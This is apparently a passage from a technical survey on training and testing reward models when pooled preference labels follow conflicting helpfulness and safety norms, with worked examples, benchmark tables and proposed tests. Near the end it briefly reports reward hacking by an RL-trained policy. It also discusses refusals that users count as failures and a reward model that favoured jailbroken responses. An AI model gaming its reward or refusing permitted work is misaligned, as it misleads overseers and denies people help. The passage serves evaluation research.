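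The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the responses people labeled and those the starting model writes. Suppose there are three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, worth 0.22, 0 and 1 to 96% of people. The other 4% value only $b$, at 1. Almost all the labels compare $a$ or $b$ with $c$. Response $b$ wins 4.9% of its comparisons with $c$, and $a$ wins 4.6%, so $b$ gets a slightly higher score. This wouldn't matter if the policy could produce $c$, which scores highest. But if the starting model almost never writes $c$, the KL limit leaves only $a$ and $b$, and RLHF favors $b$, even though about 70% of people prefer $a$ to $b$ and its average utility is five times as high. Nash learning would compare the two directly and favor $a$.

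#### The 2026 reply

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) by studying the mismatch between the preference data and the starting model. They measure it by $B$, an upper bound on the log ratio of a response's probability in the preference data to its probability under the starting model. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, they prove that distortion is of order $\beta B$, up to logarithmic factors, in a representative range of KL penalties. When the labeled responses come from the starting model itself, distortion is of order $\beta$, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

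This answers a question that Gölz and colleagues left open, and Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The reply makes a good case for ordinary RLHF when a developer collects new labels on responses from its own model. That case is weaker for pooled datasets, whose responses come from many other models. Small differences in token probability multiply over a long text. If each of a response's 200 tokens is 10% more likely under one model than under another, $B$ is at least 19. The effective mismatch may be smaller because many different wordings have the same meaning, but it is hard to know by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, and an old public pool could well be an extreme case.

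Both papers also avoid the problem of comparing people's scales by assuming that everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1. A policy can have a distortion of 1 and still ignore a minority completely, if doing so gives the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as necessary but not sufficient.

### One policy, many policies or a shared standard

Researchers disagree about whether a single policy should resolve these conflicts. Some want to keep one policy but choose the rule openly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximize average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. The worst-case rule is the special case with the strictest possible limit. If the limit is applied to single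 responses in the lock example, requiring a score of at least −1 under both norms still selects the refusal, but requiring at least −0.5 selects the partial answer. The developer can publish and revise this minimum.

They measure welfare relative to choosing between two responses at random, which gives the harm limit a natural zero. They also show that some rules give people no reason to misreport their preferences. One such rule picks a participant at random and follows that person's preferences. With one helpfulness labeler and one safety labeler, it would give full instructions half the time and never give the partial answer, so a rule that encourages honest reporting can also prevent compromise.

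The best objection to any single policy is that many disagreements don't need a collective answer. If 60% of people like direct responses and 40% want caveats, a chatbot can give each group what it prefers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses this example to argue for adapting models to individuals. It cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks.

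#### Reward models for different countries

A developer can also adapt the reward model to a group. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, started from general reward models and fine-tuned a copy for each of seven countries, using PRISM's labels. They kept mainly the pairs on which the general model disagreed with the country's label, then gave each pair the weight

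$$\min\big(1,\; e^{(g(y_+)-g(y_-))/T}\big),$$

where $g$ is the general model's score, $y_+$ is the response that the person preferred, $y_-$ is the other one, and $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall. With $T=1$, a pair on which the general model favors the rejected response by 2 points has a weight of only 0.14.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs that contradict the general model |
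|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.6% | – |
| Fine-tuned on all of a country's labels | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Fine-tuned only on disagreements, unweighted | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtered and weighted, tuned version | 63.4% | 28.7% |

These are averages over the seven countries for the smaller of the two base models. The tuned version scored 1.3 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning with much less data, but it still agreed with the general model on most of the pairs where the two disagreed. Oh and colleagues partly intended this, to avoid learning extreme or mistaken preferences. However, it means the method gives a country's labels the least weight where the conflict is sharpest. Because each PRISM conversation has only one rater, nobody can tell which of those labels reflect a shared national norm.

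#### The limits of personalization

Critics of personalization worry that giving everyone a different model would make it harder for outsiders to audit the models or hold their developers accountable. A model that knows a user's values and weaknesses could also be better at manipulating that user. Gârbacea replies that training everyone's model on majority preferences is also a form of manipulation. This is not very convincing, since a shared model doesn't need a detailed profile of each user. She does take the danger seriously, and proposes letting users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them.

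Her main answer is "bounded personalization". Style, tone, length and technical level can vary freely, while sensitive topics need safeguards. Accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to third parties must stay the same for everyone. This is a sensible division, but it means personalization can't settle the lock example. The person asking may want full instructions, while a potential burglary victim has no say in the conversation, so someone still has to set a common rule for such requests.

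A shared safety standard addresses that problem directly, and a threshold rule is an obvious way to implement it. The hardest question is who sets the threshold. If it comes from a safety dataset, a few hundred crowdworkers may end up setting the limits for everyone, including locksmiths and people locked out of their homes. Arena voters seem to regard many refusals as failures, so even treating a request as a safety matter can be controversial. Gârbacea suggests open deliberation and a way to contest the limits, but a developer would still need a rule for combining what the participants say. Restricting the shared standard to harms to other people at least reduces this problem, because questions of taste no longer need a common answer.

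## Testing a trained reward model for hidden conflict

After training a reward model, developers usually measure its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same pool. That accuracy can be high even if the model always scores pairs by one source's norm when two norms conflict.

Suppose two sources agree on 90% of the test pairs, and the reward model gets 80% of these right. On the other 10%, the sources choose opposite winners and the model always sides with the first source. (A 10% share is realistic, since Jha found that experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs.) The accuracy for each source is then

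$$\text{first: } 0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 82\%, \qquad \text{second: } 0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 0\% = 72\%.$$

If each source supplies half of the test labels, a model that always sides with the first source on contested pairs has a pooled accuracy of 77%, and so does a model that sides with each source on half of those pairs. Pooled accuracy therefore doesn't distinguish them. When the sources differ in size, the wrong model scores higher. If the first source supplies 80% of the labels, the model that always sides with it scores 80%, while the other still scores 77%. A developer who picks the most accurate of several models will therefore tend to pick one that ignores the smaller source.

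### Accuracy for each source

Measuring accuracy separately for each source reveals the gap between 82% and 72%, but the gap may exist only because the second source's labels are noisier. To find out, the developer can train another reward model on that source alone and test it on the same pairs. If it also gets 72%, the labels are hard to predict. If it gets 82%, pooling has lowered accuracy on that source by 10 points, and splitting the test pairs by type of prompt should show where the drop occurs.

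Tanwar and Atanasova made this comparison with their small reward models, adding one trained on both halves of HH-RLHF. On ordinary instructions, this mixed model was right 94.2% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 95.6%. When a correct answer competed with a superficially helpful one, it was right only 21.4% of the time, compared with 74.3% for the harmlessness model. On both tasks, the mixed model behaved almost exactly like the helpfulness model. One likely reason is that the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF has more than twice as many pairs.

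They also measured *retention*, the mixed model's accuracy on the test items that at least one specialized model got right. Retention was 87% for refusing offensive requests but only 43% for refusing dangerous ones. The 62% average over all the safety tasks hides this difference.

#### When the prompts or the style are to blame

A reward model can do badly on a source because the prompts and responses are unfamiliar, even if the labeling norm is the same. Le and colleagues studied this kind of shift with three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. In their main experiments, a small reward model labeled pairs from one dataset and a larger one learned from those labels. This setup, called weak-to-strong generalization, imitates people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. They then tested the larger model on that dataset and on the other two with the same broad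 goal.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found that gains on the training dataset poorly predicted gains on other datasets. One model trained on HelpSteer3 beat its small teacher by 0.3 points on HelpSteer3 and by 4.7 on UltraFeedback, but scored 2.6 points below the teacher on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Still, with the simplest training method, the larger model beat its teacher in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets.

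The models trained directly on the original labels are more informative about pooling because no teacher's errors affect them. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HelpSteer3 | 67.8% | 79.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | 64.9% | 72.5% |
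| HH-RLHF, harmlessness | PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 89.3% |

Across all the datasets and two model families, training on a different dataset lowered performance by 5.2 points on average. Le and colleagues stress that they can't attribute this loss to the norms, because the prompts, response styles and labeling rules all changed together. The average HelpSteer3 prompt has 565 tokens, against 162 in the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, and its preferred responses are about seven times as long.

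The last two rows suggest that differing norms are not the main problem between the two safety datasets. The model trained on HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels predicted PKU-SafeRLHF's labels better than a model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did. That would be very unlikely if the two groups of labelers often chose opposite winners on PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs. Transfer was poor only in the other direction, probably because PKU-SafeRLHF doesn't cover everything in HH-RLHF.

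When a reward model is trained on pooled datasets, low accuracy on one source may mean only that the model needs more data like that source's. Good accuracy on every source in the pool doesn't guarantee good accuracy on a new one. Separating the effect of the labeling norm from other differences between sources requires pairs each labeled under more than one norm.

### Accuracy when the prompt suggests the wrong norm

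A reward model can score well on every source by inferring the norm from the prompt, then fail when a prompt resembles one source but should be judged by the other source's norm. The pooled model that preferred jailbroken responses on a quarter of prompts had this kind of weakness. In the overlap experiment, even models given the norm did little better than chance on prompts from the other source.

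A test for this weakness needs pairs whose prompts suggest one norm but whose labels follow the other. Safety labelers could judge harmful requests disguised as ordinary work, and helpfulness labelers could judge harmless questions that sound dangerous. The developer can also use the pairs that people relabeled to check the datasets for conflict, if it kept them out of training.

When two norms disagree about a pair of responses, a single score can't satisfy both, so the developer should first decide which norm should take priority for each type of prompt, then check how often the reward model's scores match it.

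#### RMGAP

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models change their ranking of responses to suit the prompt. Their benchmark has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each contains four responses to the same task that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Language models wrote the responses, then wrote a prompt to suit each one. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt is for a precise legal definition and another is for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making twelve prompts per instance.

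Because each response is the best answer to one of the prompts, a reward model that ignored the prompt would get 50% of the pairs right and pick the best of the four responses 25% of the time. The table shows three of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested. Consistency is how often a model ranked the four responses in the same order for a prompt and its two paraphrases.

| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
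|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B), one score per response | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3 (235B), asked to rank the responses | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Tulu 3 (8B), scores implied by direct preference optimization | 55.4% | 31.1% | 58.8% |

The best models clearly use the preference in the prompt, but still choose the wrong response about half the time. The Tulu model is the most consistent of the three, perhaps because the preference has little effect on its choices. A developer should therefore interpret consistency alongside accuracy.

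RMGAP is relevant to pooling because a pooled score can satisfy several norms only if it responds to signs in the prompt of which norm applies. However, RMGAP tests only differences in style. Zhou and Li excluded refusals and used harmless safety prompts, so the Skywork model's 73% on the safety portion doesn't show that it favors refusals when they are appropriate. They also didn't compare pooled training with separate training. A low score could come from a general bias toward detailed answers, or from unfamiliarity with explicit requests about style, without any conflict in the training data. Every RMGAP prompt also indicates what the user wants, whereas the most difficult conflicts arise when two groups of labelers want different responses to the same prompt.

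A developer can adapt the design to the norms in a pool. For example, they could pair the three lock responses with a request from a student in a locksmith course, then with a request to enter a neighbor's house. A good reward model should rank the responses differently in the two cases.

### Calibration on contested pairs

Accuracy depends only on which response the model scores higher, but the size of the score gap also affects the policy. Suppose two reward models match the safety source's labels on every contested pair, but one predicts a 55% chance that labelers prefer the safer response and the other predicts 95%. The score gaps are 0.2 and 2.9. With $\eta = 1$, the first model makes the safer response about 1.2 times as likely relative to the alternative, and the second makes it 19 times as likely.

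Ideally, a reward model would be less certain about pairs that divide labelers. To test whether reward models are, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels for pairs that the published HelpSteer2 had left out. They called a pair contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

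#### Why annotators disagreed

The researchers read samples of the contested pairs and identified ten causes of disagreement. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous task | 20% | 22% |
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
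| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the model is capable of the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. The proportions they assign to each cause are approximate, because the researchers agreed only moderately when they assigned causes independently (a kappa of about 0.6). The rate of disagreement alone would not support their conclusion, because four annotators who share a norm but are each right only 80% of the time would split on 59% of pairs.

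These disagreements occurred between people working on the same dataset, so they aren't necessarily conflicts between labeling norms. The table is still useful for designing a test. Only about one contested pair in twenty involved a choice between complying and refusing, so a random sample of contested pairs would mostly test preferences about length and formatting. To test a conflict over refusals, the developer has to deliberately select pairs that involve that choice.

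#### Similar gaps on agreed and contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

| Training labels | Agreed pairs | Contested pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| MultiPref, all annotators | 66.9% | 66.3% |
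| HelpSteer2, majority | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| HelpSteer2, all annotators | 71.8% | 67.8% |

Training on every annotator's label made the models less certain overall, but the drop in certainty was barely larger on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Using small score gaps to find contested pairs would have worked slightly worse than guessing. In a random draw of one contested pair and one agreed pair, the contested pair had the smaller gap only 44–49% of the time.

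This seems to contradict the lock example, in which opposite labels pushed the scores together. The results probably differ because a network has to predict from the text alone which pairs will divide people. If it can't, it learns an intermediate level of certainty both for pairs that divide people and for pairs that don't. A small score gap is therefore an unreliable sign of conflict, and labelers may still disagree when the gap is large.

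Overall calibration can also hide the problem, as it did with the two restaurant critics, because overconfidence on contested pairs can cancel underconfidence on agreed ones. The developer should therefore measure calibration error separately for contested pairs.

#### Which labels to use for the test

The test should compare predictions with the share of people who chose each response, not with the majority's choice. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) gives an example from language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. If 62% of people think the sentence follows, a model that predicts 62% is exactly right, but a calibration test against the majority label treats it as underconfident.

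Fang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in training. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model on MultiPref's majority labels instead of its vote shares, its accuracy on RewardBench rose by 4 points, but the mean squared error of its predicted probabilities on Arena votes rose from 0.236 to 0.295. That is worse than always predicting 50%, which would have given an error of 0.25.

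Measuring vote shares takes several labels per pair. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 labels for each comparison of answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well when annotators' tastes differed, even though the answers were of similar overall quality. A developer rarely needs 25 labels per pair, but should use one set of labels to find the contested pairs and a fresh set to measure calibration. Pairs selected because their labels split will look evenly divided on those same labels, even if the split happened by chance.

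Models that predict a distribution of scores can help decide which pairs should get the extra labels. Zhang and colleagues trained such models on either the strength of each preference or individual ratings. In random comparisons between a contested pair and an agreed pair, these models gave the contested pair the higher disagreement score 58–65% of the time. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a newer design that more often predicts a distribution with several separate peaks when human ratings are more divided.

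### Best-of-n selection and policy training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that a reward model's ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with the quality of the policy trained on it. One reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, although some errors have no effect on the policy and others help it. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predict policy quality better, but the correlation can still be weak. Checking which responses the reward model scores highest when the norms conflict is therefore also useful.

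The test that takes the least compute is best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. Suppose the language model gives full lock-picking instructions 5% of the time, and the reward model ranks them first whenever they appear. The chance of selecting the instructions is then 19% with four responses and 56% with sixteen. A developer can plot how often the selected response follows each norm as $n$ grows, and compare the curves with those of reward models trained on each source alone.

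The developer can find suitable prompts by scoring the same responses with those separate reward models and counting how often the models order a pair the same way. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) uses this measure to compare objectives. Unrelated scores are expected to agree 50% of the time. Agreement far below that on one type of prompt suggests a collision, but agreement near 50% is ambiguous. In one summarization experiment, two reward models ordered responses almost independently, yet policies trained with different weightings of the two rewards got only slightly different scores.

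#### Judging the selected responses

People working under each norm should judge the selected responses, since a single AI judge would apply its own norm. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs, about as often as on agreed pairs. When annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, it favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. It also preferred refusals that suggested a solution to those that only said the model couldn't help. Such a judge could make a policy that had stopped following the safety norm appear to have improved. Newer judges may have different biases, so a developer who uses one should first test it on pairs with known labels under each norm.

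#### Training an actual policy

Best-of-n selection can only choose among responses the starting model writes, while reinforcement learning can push a policy toward responses the starting model rarely produces. Fang and colleagues trained two Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref, one on vote shares and the other on majority labels. The two did about equally well in best-of-n selection, but during reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-label model soon deteriorated through reward hacking.

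The final test therefore requires a short reinforcement learning run with the KL penalty the developer plans to use. At several points during the run, the policy should answer the same set of contested prompts, and labelers should record how often it complies fully, complies partly or refuses. If the reward model's score keeps rising while approval under one norm falls, the policy is overriding that norm, even if average approval is still improving.
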